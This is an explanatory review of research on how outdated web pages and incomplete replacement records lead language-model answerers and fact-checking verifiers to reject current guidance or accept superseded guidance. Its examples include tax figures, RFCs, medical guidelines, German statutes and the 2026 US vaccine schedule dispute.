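Official guidance mostly changes slowly, so the best schedule would keep visiting it. But a crawler has to use a page's past changes to predict when it will change next. Grimes and colleagues assigned a penalty to each visit and to each hour a stored copy was outdated. For slow pages, they found that the best interval between visits grows with the square root of the average time between changes. If a visit carries the same penalty as 100 hours of staleness, a page that changes once a year should get a visit about every 55 days, and one that changes every 12 years about every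 six months. A crawler relying on such a history would have had no basis for visiting sooner in October 2026, when the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists replaced its menopause guidelines after 12 years.

Checking whether a page has changed before downloading it again would avoid some unnecessary downloads. But when Mansoor and colleagues tried this on live websites, only 11.3% of servers replied that a page was unmodified.

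### Fresh copies of old guidance

If every copy in the index matches its live page, the index is perfectly fresh by Cho and Garcia-Molina's measure. A search can still return mostly old guidance, because many live pages are themselves out of date.

A search on July 18, 2025, two weeks after the new law was signed, for a single filer's standard deduction for tax year 2025 might return one new article with the current figure of $15,750 and nine news stories, bank guides and tax blogs from before the law that give $15,000. The older pages have had months to attract links, so the new article could rank sixth. A verifier that reads the top five results would then find five sources for the outdated figure and none for the current one. Adding $15,750 to the query should move the new article up, but the old pages may still fill most of the other places.

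More frequent crawling can't fix this, because the nine pages change only when their owners revise them. If the owners do so as quickly as Wikipedia's editors updated drug pages in the study that RAPS described, about four of the nine would have the new figure by July 18, and about six eventually. If the crawler visits every 30 days and the four owners made their edits an average of one week before July 18, the index would have picked up only about one of those edits by that date.

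| State of the index | Results with $15,000 | Results with $15,750 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly fresh, no old pages revised | 9 | 1 |
| Perfectly fresh, four old pages revised | 5 | 5 |
| Refetched every 30 days, four old pages revised | 8 | 2 |
| Perfectly fresh, six old pages revised | 3 | 7 |

Even in the last row, the three remaining old pages can be enough for VeriScore to fail $15,750.

Ranking newer pages higher would help, but a page's age is hard to establish. *Navigating the Shift* (2026), a comparison of sources from Google and AI answer engines, used the publication date when a page also had a modification date. The FDA's hormone therapy announcement would count as a November 2025 page under that rule, despite its later edit. A new date also doesn't guarantee current information, because a blog post published today can repeat last year's figure.

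Real search results can be just as mixed. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, gave the same AI agent 100 difficult questions with each of three search services. A second model labeled whether the results supported or contradicted the right answer. Based on what the agent could see before opening a page, Brave returned 0.92 contradicting results for every supporting one, Tavily 1.87 and Firecrawl 2.59. The first search returned a supporting result for only 24 of the 100 questions with Brave, 12 with Tavily and 9 with Firecrawl. A supporting result ranked first for only 5, 9 and 2 questions, respectively.

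These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary questions. The test set was deliberately hard, and 57 of the 100 questions were labeled as having conflicting search results. The contradictions include answers that were never right as well as outdated ones.

One of Selvam and Ghosh's examples resembles the confusion over tax years. An agent was asked how many winning seasons Blake Shelton had between 2015 and 2023. One search snippet listed the correct five, but others repeated his accurate lifetime total of nine. The agent answered nine without opening any pages.

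## What a language model does with an outdated document

An outdated page in the search results does harm only if the language model reading it relies on it. The model might instead use the current answer from its training, or give the page less weight because it is old. Most experiments on this question have tested models that answer questions using retrieved documents, and fewer have tested verifiers.

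### When the only document is outdated

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 "knowledge reversals", questions to which official sources have changed their answer. Of these, 87 concern medicine, 100 law, 60 software and 70 the policies of online platforms. A well-known legal reversal came in 2024, when the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, the decision that had required courts to defer to federal agencies for four decades.

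The model first answers a question without a document. It then answers the same question with a one-line document that gives a year and the official recommendation at that time. An answer counts as flipped if it was right without the document but not with it. The flip rate is the number of flipped answers divided by the number that were right without the document, so questions the model initially got wrong don't affect it.

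On the medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, lost 16 of its 53 right answers (30%), and Alibaba's similarly small Qwen2.5-7B lost 19 of 51 (37%). The prompt was neutral and did not tell the models to trust the document. When the researchers added an instruction to use the documentation and to follow it if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the losses rose to 35 for Llama (66%) and 38 for Qwen (75%). In each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

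Labeling the document "most current" had less effect. Without the instruction, the label raised Qwen's losses to 61% but made no clear difference to Llama's, and with the instruction it added almost nothing for either model.

The next table gives the share of right answers that each model lost when the prompt had both the label and the instruction.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
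|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |

The larger models, with about ten times as many parameters, did worse in medicine and mostly better in software, so size alone did not protect them. The instruction also had a larger effect in medicine than in the other fields. On legal questions, Llama-3.1-8B lost 17% of its right answers under the neutral prompt and 20% under the strongest one. Across the three fields other than medicine, the two small models lost 15% to 44% of their right answers under the neutral prompt, and the label and instruction together added 3 to 27 percentage points to that loss.

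These models date from 2024, but a much stronger one, an April 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did no better in medicine. Without a document, it answered at least 92% of the questions in each field correctly. When given one outdated document, it lost 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The last two samples are too small to conclude much from.

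Ahmed and colleagues also gave the same six open models the up-to-date version of each medical document, again with the instruction to follow it. The models corrected 97–100% of the answers they had got wrong without the document and kept all the answers they had got right. Under the same instruction, they gave up most of their right medical answers when the document was outdated.

A one-line document is an artificial test, since a real web page has more context and sometimes a notice that its content is historical. But it is fairly similar to the search snippets that VeriScore uses.

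### Dates and end dates

An outdated document and a current one recommend different things, so a model might prefer one for reasons unrelated to time. To rule this out, Ahmed and colleagues ran another test in which they changed only the date of the question.

The standard deduction can illustrate the design. A model reads the IRS announcement of October 2024, which gives $15,000 for tax year 2025, and must choose whether the deduction is $15,000 or $15,750 as of March 2025. It then gets the same prompt with the date changed to August 2025. A model that accounts for when the announcement applied should change its answer to $15,750.

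The researchers did this for 50 reversals whose dates they could confirm in official sources. In one version, the prompt gave only the date of the document and the date of the question. Two other versions also stated when the old evidence stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table. The score is the percentage of old answers to questions dated while the evidence was valid, minus the percentage to questions dated after it expired. A model that ignores the date scores 0, and one that always switches correctly scores 100.

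| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |

With dates alone, the two large models switched for only 6 or 7 of the 50 questions. With an explicit end date, they switched for 47 to 50. The small models also improved but remained unreliable.

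The scores in the "dates only" column are low partly because the task leaves out information the model needs. Nobody could tell from a document dated October 2024 and a question dated August 2025 that Congress changed the law in July. Most rules don't change in a given year, so a careful person with no other information might also give the old answer. The model has to recall the change from training, and it often can't recall recent changes. When the prompt gives the end date, the model only has to compare two dates.

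An experiment on the models' internal activity supports this reading. The researchers took pairs of prompts that differed only in the question's date and copied the large models' internal activity at that date from one prompt into the other. This shifted the preference between the two answers almost exactly as much as changing the date in the prompt did. Copying the activity at the document's date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect. Some of the components involved also helped the models make ordinary date comparisons and decide whether a number exceeded a threshold. The test covered only 20 questions per model, all of which the model had already handled correctly.

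A page's publication date is therefore much less useful to a verifier than the date its content stopped applying, but web pages usually give only the publication date. The October 2024 announcement could not have included the date it would stop applying, because nobody knew it yet.

A model can label a document as outdated and still lose right answers when told to follow it. In a separate prompt, Ahmed and colleagues asked the two small models whether each medical recommendation was current, superseded or uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B called all 87 outdated recommendations superseded, but also 39 of the 87 up-to-date ones. Qwen2.5-7B called 76 of the outdated ones uncertain and only one superseded. When the models were then told to follow the document in their answers, Llama still lost 35 of 53 right answers on recommendations it had called superseded, and Qwen lost 36 of 49 on those it had called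 uncertain. The instruction explains part of this, but a verifier's instructions are similar.

### When old and new documents arrive together

A search often returns both the current and the outdated version of a document. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HOH*, built a large test of this situation from monthly copies of Wikipedia. They compared successive versions of each article, used language models to find factual changes, and turned each change into a question with a current and an outdated answer. For example, the July and August 2024 versions of the article on the basketball player Russell Westbrook name different teams because he moved from the Los Angeles Clippers to the Denver Nuggets that summer. The collection has 96,124 questions and 219,463 documents, and the main tests used a sample of 10,000 questions.

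The prompt gave the models more help than the one in the neutral test by Ahmed and colleagues. It included the current date and the date each passage was last changed, and told the model to prefer the most current information. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −1. The table gives average scores multiplied by 100. The first column of scores is for prompts containing the current passage and a similar passage without the answer. The other columns are for prompts containing the current passage and an outdated one, in different orders.

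| Model | Current and unhelpful | Current and outdated, by relevance | Current and outdated, newest first | Current and outdated, oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89 | 73 | 84 | 61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86 | 51 | 56 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76 | 34 | 8 | 62 |

Because each wrong answer subtracts a point, scores fall faster than accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 89 to 73 as its right answers fell from 93% to 83% and its wrong answers rose from 4% to 10%. The drop was much larger for the small models. Unhelpful passages did comparatively little harm, and adding five more lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score by only about one point.

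The Llama models did best with the newest passage first and Qwen2.5-7B did best with it last, though the order should make no difference because every passage had a date. With five unhelpful passages added and the newest passage first, Qwen's score fell to −3, meaning it gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones. A verifier this sensitive to order would sometimes pass or fail a claim because of where a page ranked.

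Ouyang and colleagues also found that the models gave more wrong answers when the search returned only an outdated passage than when it returned nothing relevant. The outdated passage led them to answer confidently, whereas they more often responded "I don't know" when the search returned nothing relevant.

Without any preference for newer documents, the search engine that the researchers built for the test included an outdated document in its top five results for 88% of the questions and a current one for 87%. With such a preference, it still included an outdated document for 50% of the questions, but the share with a current one fell to 70%.

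The outdated passages were earlier versions of the same article and matched the current one almost word for word, whereas real old pages vary more. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) identifies another weakness: nearly every misleading document in the test is older than the right one, so a model could do well simply by choosing the newest.

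They therefore built a smaller test of 144 questions with more varied documents. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2026, answered 70.8% correctly when it saw only the right documents. Its accuracy fell to 64.6% with outdated documents added, and the number of outdated documents made no significant difference.

Accuracy fell further, to 55.6%, when the mixture included pages that answered a slightly different question, such as articles about the wrong tax year. Many of these pages were newer than the right one. Adding invented facts and old pages with new dates lowered accuracy to 43.1%, and hiding the web addresses as well lowered it to 34.0%. GPT-5.4-mini evidently used dates and addresses to choose which pages to rely on. Accuracy dropped by 7.3 points when the researchers swapped the dates of the right and outdated documents without changing the text.

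A newer model can thus often pick out the current page among old ones if that page is present and the dates are accurate. GPT-5.5 lost 74 of 83 medical answers when the prompt contained no current document. The two experiments used different models and questions, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that search results are most dangerous when every page is old. This is most likely just after guidance changes, or when developers filled an evidence cache before the change.

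### From answering to judging

Ahmed, Ouyang, Hu and their colleagues all tested models that write answers rather than check them. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests models that review finished answers, and it distinguishes the two tasks because a reviewer can also raise a false alarm about a correct answer.

Some of the findings should carry over to claim checking, because verifiers are often the same general-purpose language models and read the same kinds of text. If a model can't infer from two dates that a rule has changed, giving it a different task won't supply the missing information. Sensitivity to passage order may also carry over, though order could affect a verdict on a claim differently from how it affects an answer.

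The effect can be expected to be stronger in a verifier, because a verifier is usually instructed to go by the evidence, whereas a model that answers questions can use any means to get them right, including its own memory. The prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) is typical. It allows the verdict "supported" only if the cited passages establish the whole claim, and it requires "refuted" if a passage directly contradicts any part of it. This is close to the instruction that doubled the losses in the medical test.

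Search results that mix old and current pages may also help a verifier less than they helped GPT-5.4-mini, which could ignore old pages when it had the right one. Under VeriScore's rules, a single old page can make a current claim fail.

But verifiers don't always follow the document they are given. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models judge claims and cite the sentences they relied on, then deleted those sentences and asked again. A verifier that depended on the evidence should have replied that too little remained. The models often repeated their verdict, citing some other sentence or none. In such cases, a verifier that remembers the current answer might still give it when shown an outdated page.

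Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found something similar in models that grade answers against a reference answer. They gave 13 models a wrong reference and tested whether the models would still grade by it, as instructed. On science questions with a randomly chosen replacement, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% because it kept relying on what it had learned in training. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. If newer models in general follow the supplied text this closely, they are better graders, but an outdated reference is also more likely to mislead them.

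A model's memory seems to give the least protection against an outdated document when the claim is time-sensitive. Lee and colleagues found that models overrode the reference mostly on stable, well-known facts and followed it more often on fast-changing ones, presumably because they were less confident about those. GPT-4o's accuracy fell less when the wrong reference was plausible, and an outdated tax figure is more plausible than a randomly substituted one.

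The closest test of verifiers themselves is *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026). Seven models judged claims several times without evidence. For the claims a model got right every time, the researchers then supplied evidence altered to contradict the correct verdict. The models gave up between 28% (DeepSeek-V3) and 70% (Llama3-8B) of these correct verdicts, which is similar to the range for outdated documents in question answering. But this evidence was false, whereas an outdated official page is genuine and may be more convincing.

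A model's memory helps only if it is current, which it often isn't. Ahmed and colleagues tested 12 models on long-settled and recent medical reversals without giving them any documents. The models got 88–100% of the long-settled ones right and 61–90% of the recent ones, though the recent questions may also have been harder.

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, reported outdated medical knowledge in all eight models they tested. Their test, MedChangeQA, has 512 questions from Cochrane reviews (systematic summaries of medical research) whose conclusions had changed in a later edition. The models gave the outdated verdict 32–41% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because random guessing among the three possible verdicts would pick the outdated one a third of the time. However, six of the eight models matched the old verdicts slightly better than the new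 ones. One likely cause is that older reviews have had longer to spread across the web. In the training text of the one model whose data the researchers could search, newer reviews were mentioned less often.

Outdated memory could cause false rejections even when the search works. Sun and colleagues gave their verifiers accurate evidence for true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that the models had misjudged without it. Llama3-8B then misjudged only 3% of the claims, but Gemini 2.5 Flash misjudged 74% and Microsoft's Phi-4 75%. Llama3-8B, the best at accepting these claims, was also the most easily misled by altered evidence, so a developer choosing a verifier may have to accept more of one error to reduce the other.

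None of these experiments gave a verifier real outdated guidance and measured how often it rejected the current answer and accepted the old one. Ordinary fact-checking test sets are a poor substitute because their evidence also becomes outdated. *CAAFC* (2026) identified 57 claims in AVeriTeC, a widely used set, for which newer search results pointed to a different verdict from the stored evidence. Hu and colleagues found that about three quarters of the errors in their reference answers were answers that had changed since they were written.

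The 317 reversals would suit such an experiment. A researcher could submit the current and superseded answers as separate claims, and give the verifier the outdated document alone, both documents, or the outdated document with its end date. The results would show how many of the errors come from missing evidence and how many from the way the verifier uses the evidence it has.

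## How a verifier decides which version governs

A verifier that finds both an old text and a new one has to work out how they relate. The new text may replace the old one entirely, as the July 2025 tax law replaced the $15,000 figure. It may amend one point and leave the rest in force, as when Germany let tenants object by e-mail to the end of a lease but still accepted signed letters. Or it may only accompany the old text, as a summary or commentary does. The verifier also has to determine which text was in force on the as-of date. That isn't always the latest one published by then, because many rules take effect weeks after publication.

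Dates and titles are weak evidence of how two texts relate. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected revisions of clinical guidelines for *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They started from 3,411 guideline histories that Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) had assembled for *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. GPT-5 sorted the pairs of older and newer documents into seven groups, including direct revisions, parallel publications of the same version, summaries, related guidelines and commentaries. It was instructed not to call a pair a revision merely because one document came later, had a similar title or cited the other. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 1,266 trusted links between versions. VeriScore would have to make the same judgment from at most ten search snippets.

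### Records with gaps

A verifier should easily be able to tell which version governs when the publisher's record of replacements is current, but such records fall behind. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tests what language models do when the record is incomplete. It uses RFCs, the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet standards. The RFC index lists replacements separately from updates, in which a newer RFC amends an older one that stays in force.

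The researchers picked 48 RFC replacements and wrote four question-and-answer pairs for each. Every question asks which document specifies a subject as of a given date. One answer is outdated because it cites the old RFC for a date after its replacement. The other three are correct: one cites the new RFC, one cites the old RFC for a date before its replacement, and one cites a different old RFC that a newer one has updated but not replaced. A verifier that rejected every old RFC would catch the outdated answer but also reject two correct ones.

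Four models received the titles, dates and abstracts of the older and newer RFCs and checked the answers. The researchers had deleted any sentence in the abstracts that announced the replacement. A model got credit for catching an outdated answer only if it gave the replacement as its reason.

When the prompt also included an accurate line from the index about the cited RFC, each model caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated answers. A simple lookup would have caught all 48. The researchers then randomly removed half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced RFCs as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 corresponding outdated answers each model caught.

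| Model | Texts, no record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", labeled an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four models did better with no record than with one that wrongly listed the RFC as in force. With the wrong record, they missed 77 outdated answers in total and passed 75 of these without any objection. Gemini passed the outdated answer even in two cases where the newer RFC's title lists the old one as now "Historic". Catches also fell in a second random selection of 24 gaps, half of which were new, from 22 to 4 for Gemini and from 19 to 12 for Claude.

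It was reasonable for the models to rely on the record, because nothing in the prompt suggested that it was incomplete. The record also prevented mistakes. Given only the texts, the models each wrongly rejected 6 to 9 of the 48 correct answers that cited an updated RFC. With the "in force" line, which was accurate for those RFCs, three of the models rejected none and Claude rejected 4.

The wording "No replacement recorded" was accurate for the 24 gaps, but it recovered few of the lost catches. The warning and the "unverified" label recovered most of them for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, although Claude had lost so few that its improvement is not statistically clear. The false rejections also returned. With the warning, GPT-5.5 again rejected 8 of the answers citing an updated RFC, Gemini 6 and Claude 7, about as many as from the texts alone. Since the record was correct about all of those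 RFCs, these models seem to have disregarded it rather than judging it case by case. Neither change had much effect on Gemma.

A warning therefore reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The tradeoff was worthwhile for Gemini, which caught 21 more of the 24 outdated answers and wrongly rejected 6 more of the 48 correct ones. It would be less favorable in a collection where most documents have been amended and few replaced.

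The models failed to report disagreements between the record and the texts partly because the reply format gave them no way to do so. When the researchers added that option, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 gaps, and the other models used it for three at most.

Without a record, the models seem to have relied on how similar the documents were. In 33 of the 48 replacements, the old and new RFCs had nearly the same title. Gemma caught 29 of the 33 outdated answers in that group but only 2 of the other 15, and Claude caught 30 of the 33 and 7 of the 15. GPT-5.5 did best on the pairs with different titles, catching 13 of 15. Whenever a model mistook an update for a replacement, the titles were nearly identical.

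Similar wording is a good clue that one internet standard replaces another, because a replacement often repeats much of the old abstract. This clue works poorly for law. For example, nothing in the title of the One, Big, Beautiful Bill Act connects it with Rev. Proc. 2024-40, even though the Act overrode that document's deduction table.

The test also shows why a verifier's reasons matter. When they judged from the texts alone, the models almost never claimed that a new RFC was out of date. But Gemini objected on other grounds to 22 of the 48 answers that cited the new RFC, Claude and Gemma to 19 each, and GPT-5.5 to 10. The researchers suspect that their question format caused these objections, since each question contained the old document's title. A scoring system that failed an answer for any objection would have rejected many current answers for reasons unrelated to time.

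The test can't rank the four models reliably because it uses only 48 replacements from one series. It also covers only replacements of whole documents, whereas most legal changes are partial. The researchers removed links at random, but real records are more likely to lack the newest changes. The gaps in those records would then fall in the weeks after a change, when old pages also dominate the search results.

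### Answers that are only half updated

Even when a verifier knows which text governs, an answer may reflect only part of the change. Zeng and colleagues measured how often this happens in medicine. Their collection, ChronoEvo, has 1,709 changes to individual recommendations from 308 pairs of older and newer guidelines. These include new recommendations, withdrawn ones, and changes in dose or patient eligibility.

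The researchers gave 14 models the old recommendation along with evidence from the new guideline, so the models did not have to search. GPT-5 then scored each answer on whether it recognized the change, whether it was clinically correct, and whether it fully incorporated the new recommendation. The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | Recognized the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
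|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the best of the 14 models, but about a fifth of its answers still recognized the change without fully adopting it. Larger models in the same family usually scored higher on all three measures, but the gap between recognizing a change and adopting it did not shrink reliably.

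Only a minority of the incomplete answers repeated old guidance. Qwen3-4B, which the researchers studied most closely, did not fully incorporate the new guidance in 41.5% of its answers, but kept outdated content in 5.9%. More often it left out a detail or a critical condition, or misstated the strength of the recommendation or which patients the recommendation covered. Outdated content was more common when the guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7%) than when it had added a new one (3.0%).

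An instruction to put the updated evidence first reduced the share of answers that kept the old content from 5.9% to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference that could be chance.

An answer can leave out part of a change and still be acceptable. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and judged that 144 did not fully incorporate the change, of which 61 were clinically wrong and 83 were acceptable. A verifier would reject those 83 if it failed every incomplete answer, or accept the 61 that could mislead a doctor if it passed them all. The sample deliberately overrepresented some types of change, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

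Omissions are hard for existing verifiers to detect. Suppose an answer about hormone therapy correctly lists the risks that the FDA asked manufacturers to remove from the boxed warning, but leaves out the risk that remains in the boxed warning for estrogen-only products. A verifier that splits the answer into claims would find support for each one, and a verifier that checks the whole answer for consistency would find no contradictions. To notice the omission, a verifier would have to start from the new guidance, list the points that matter to the person asking, and look for each in the answer.

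A capable model can do this kind of comparison fairly well. GPT-5's scores for full incorporation matched the clinicians' judgment on 85.3% of the 300 answers, though GPT-5 was more lenient, passing 57.3% of the answers while the clinicians passed 52.0%. GPT-5 had helped extract and verify the changes in the collection, which may have made its scoring look more consistent than it would be elsewhere. Scoring by a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed nearly the same gap between recognizing changes and adopting them.

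### When the older text governs

A verifier that always prefers the newest text will reject answers that were correct on their as-of date. In the pilot for the RFC test, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 outdated answers, matching the leading models. But it also rejected 43 of the 48 answers that cited the same RFCs at dates before their replacement, because it was rejecting old documents regardless of the as-of date. Adding two worked examples to the prompt, including one of a correct answer, cut these false rejections to 5. The four models in the main test each made this mistake at most three times.

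Prior and colleagues tested five models on 312 questions about German statutes whose answers depend on which version governs. A language model drafted 697 questions, and legal experts kept the 312 that were sound. In 115 of these, the answer depends on an amendment that took effect after the model's training data ended. In another 113, an older version of one provision governs. The remaining 84 require several provisions, at least one of them in an older version.

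The models answered under four conditions: with no documents, with web search, and with provisions selected in two different ways from a database of every version of each statute. In both database conditions, a program read the date of the events from the question and excluded any version not in force then. One condition then selected provisions by their similarity to the question, and the other had the model choose them from the statute's table of contents. The table gives the percentage of answers whose legal conclusion was fully correct.

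| Model and question type | No documents | Web search | Database, by similarity | Database, by contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, recent amendment | 40 | 47 | 83 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, recent amendment | 24 | 63 | 87 | 83 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, older provision | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older provision | 35 | 64 | 79 | 81 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, older provision | 37 | 40 | 50 | 44 |
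| ChatGPT-5.2, several provisions | 43 | 39 | 57 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, several provisions | 26 | 64 | 74 | 79 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, several provisions | 27 | 30 | 39 | 45 |

The date-filtered database beat web search in every row, and how provisions were chosen made little difference. Web search helped the Claude models a great deal but did not help ChatGPT-5.2 on questions governed by older law.

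Many of the questions are yes-or-no, so some correct conclusions were lucky. Without documents, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion for 40% of the recent amendments, but its reasoning was never fully correct. Its reasoning was fully correct in 3% of answers with web search and in 46–50% with the database. A verifier that checked only the conclusion would have accepted many answers that applied the wrong version of the law.

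Prior and colleagues looked for a preference for newer law by comparing the models' scores on questions about events before and after October 30, 2014. With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 lower on the older events, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the other conditions, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. The researchers suspect that search engines favor newer pages and so return the current statute. Pages with the old wording may also be scarce. The researchers describe their evidence for a preference in the models themselves as mixed.

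*Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of such a preference by changing only the dates. Many search systems use a language model to reorder the results before anyone reads them. The researchers took 100 passages per query, already ranked by a model, and gave them invented publication dates one year apart, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the last. Then the model ranked the passages again.

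All seven models moved newer-looking passages up. The average date of the top ten rose by between 0.8 years (Qwen2.5-72B) and 4.8 years (Llama-3-8B), and one passage moved 95 places. These increases are small compared with the 90 years that a complete reversal of the list would have produced. Part of the shift may be ordinary instability in the rankings, because the ten oldest dates started at the top and almost any reshuffling would have made the top ten newer.

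A second experiment avoids that problem. The researchers asked each of four open models to choose the more relevant of two passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant. They then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again. The most affected model switched its choice in 25% of pairs on average. Because the passages were about equally good, the dates may have decided choices that were already close. The models in both experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and the larger ones were generally less affected.

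A mild preference for newer pages helps a verifier answer questions about today's rule, but it hurts when the question is whether an accountant gave sound advice in April 2025, because pages from that spring are the best evidence. Fang and colleagues also point out that a site owner can make a page look newer by correcting a typo.

A verifier can't rely on its model's memory of older guidance either. Guan and colleagues wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about medical recommendations that had changed. The options were the current recommendation, the old one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". They asked models what the current guideline recommends, then asked again with the year changed to that of the older guideline. Depending on the model, accuracy on the older guideline was 25% to 54% of accuracy on the current one.

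They also asked some models whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations, based on the latest guideline available in each year from 2000 to 2026. A model that knew when the guideline changed would switch its answers in that year. GPT-5 did this for 3.6% of the guidelines and GPT-4.1 for 1.8%, while three smaller models never did. The test is strict because it allows few mistakes across 54 answers per guideline, but GPT-5's answers formed no coherent pattern for 78% of the guidelines.

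Search tools helped unevenly. The next table compares two models without search and with two research systems, ToolUniverse and Biomni, that can look up medical papers.

| Model and search system | Current guideline | Older guideline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no search | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5, ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5, Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4.1, no search | 78.1% | 27.4% |
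| GPT-4.1, ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1, Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |

GPT-5 improved substantially with ToolUniverse, by 14 points, but still got almost half the questions about older guidelines wrong. GPT-4.1 remained close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four recommendations. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the system had found the right guideline, but a web search added conflicting documents and the model answered wrongly.

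### When authorities disagree

Sometimes the newest statement comes from a body that can't change the rule by itself, or a court suspends the change. Both happened to the US childhood vaccine schedule in 2026.

The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), a doctors' group, had published a single childhood vaccine schedule since 1995, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pediatricians urge Americans to stick with previous vaccine schedule despite CDC’s changes* (2026). In 2025 the CDC stopped recommending COVID-19 vaccines for all children, and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. replaced all 17 members of the panel that advises the agency on vaccines. On January 5, 2026, the CDC cut its list of diseases that every child should be vaccinated against from 17 to 11. Three weeks later the AAP issued its own schedule, covering 18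 diseases, and said it no longer endorsed the CDC's, as Reyner (2026) reported in *Pediatrics Group Breaks With CDC on 2026 Child Vaccines*.

On March 16, in a lawsuit brought by the AAP and other medical groups, a federal judge suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 panel members and the new panel's votes. The preliminary order applies while the case continues, as Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) explains. It restored the schedule in place before January 2026, according to CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026).

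On August 10, President Trump signed an executive order that again endorsed the list of 11 diseases. It also called for splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella shot into three, as Mosbergen (2026) reported in *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*. A physician pointed out in Homeland Security News Wire's *Executive Order on Vaccines Bypasses an Evidence‑Based Process* that an executive order can't by itself change which vaccines are recommended. In *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), KFF also judged an immediate or sweeping effect unlikely.

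The vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhea in infants, shows the result:

| As-of date | CDC schedule | AAP schedule |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Recommended for all children | Recommended for all children |
| February 2026 | Not recommended for all | Recommended for all children |
| April 2026 | Recommended for all, under the court's order | Recommended for all children |
| September 2026 | Recommended for all, under the court's order | Recommended for all children |

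A verifier could reject the correct answer for September 2026 by relying on either January's news stories or the August order. The news stories accurately report that the CDC had dropped the general recommendation, but they have been outdated since March 16. The August order is newer than the court's ruling and lists rotavirus among the vaccines that families should decide on with a doctor. That is the White House's position, but the order did not change the schedule. A verifier that preferred the newest official text would therefore get this wrong even with a complete, up-to-date index.

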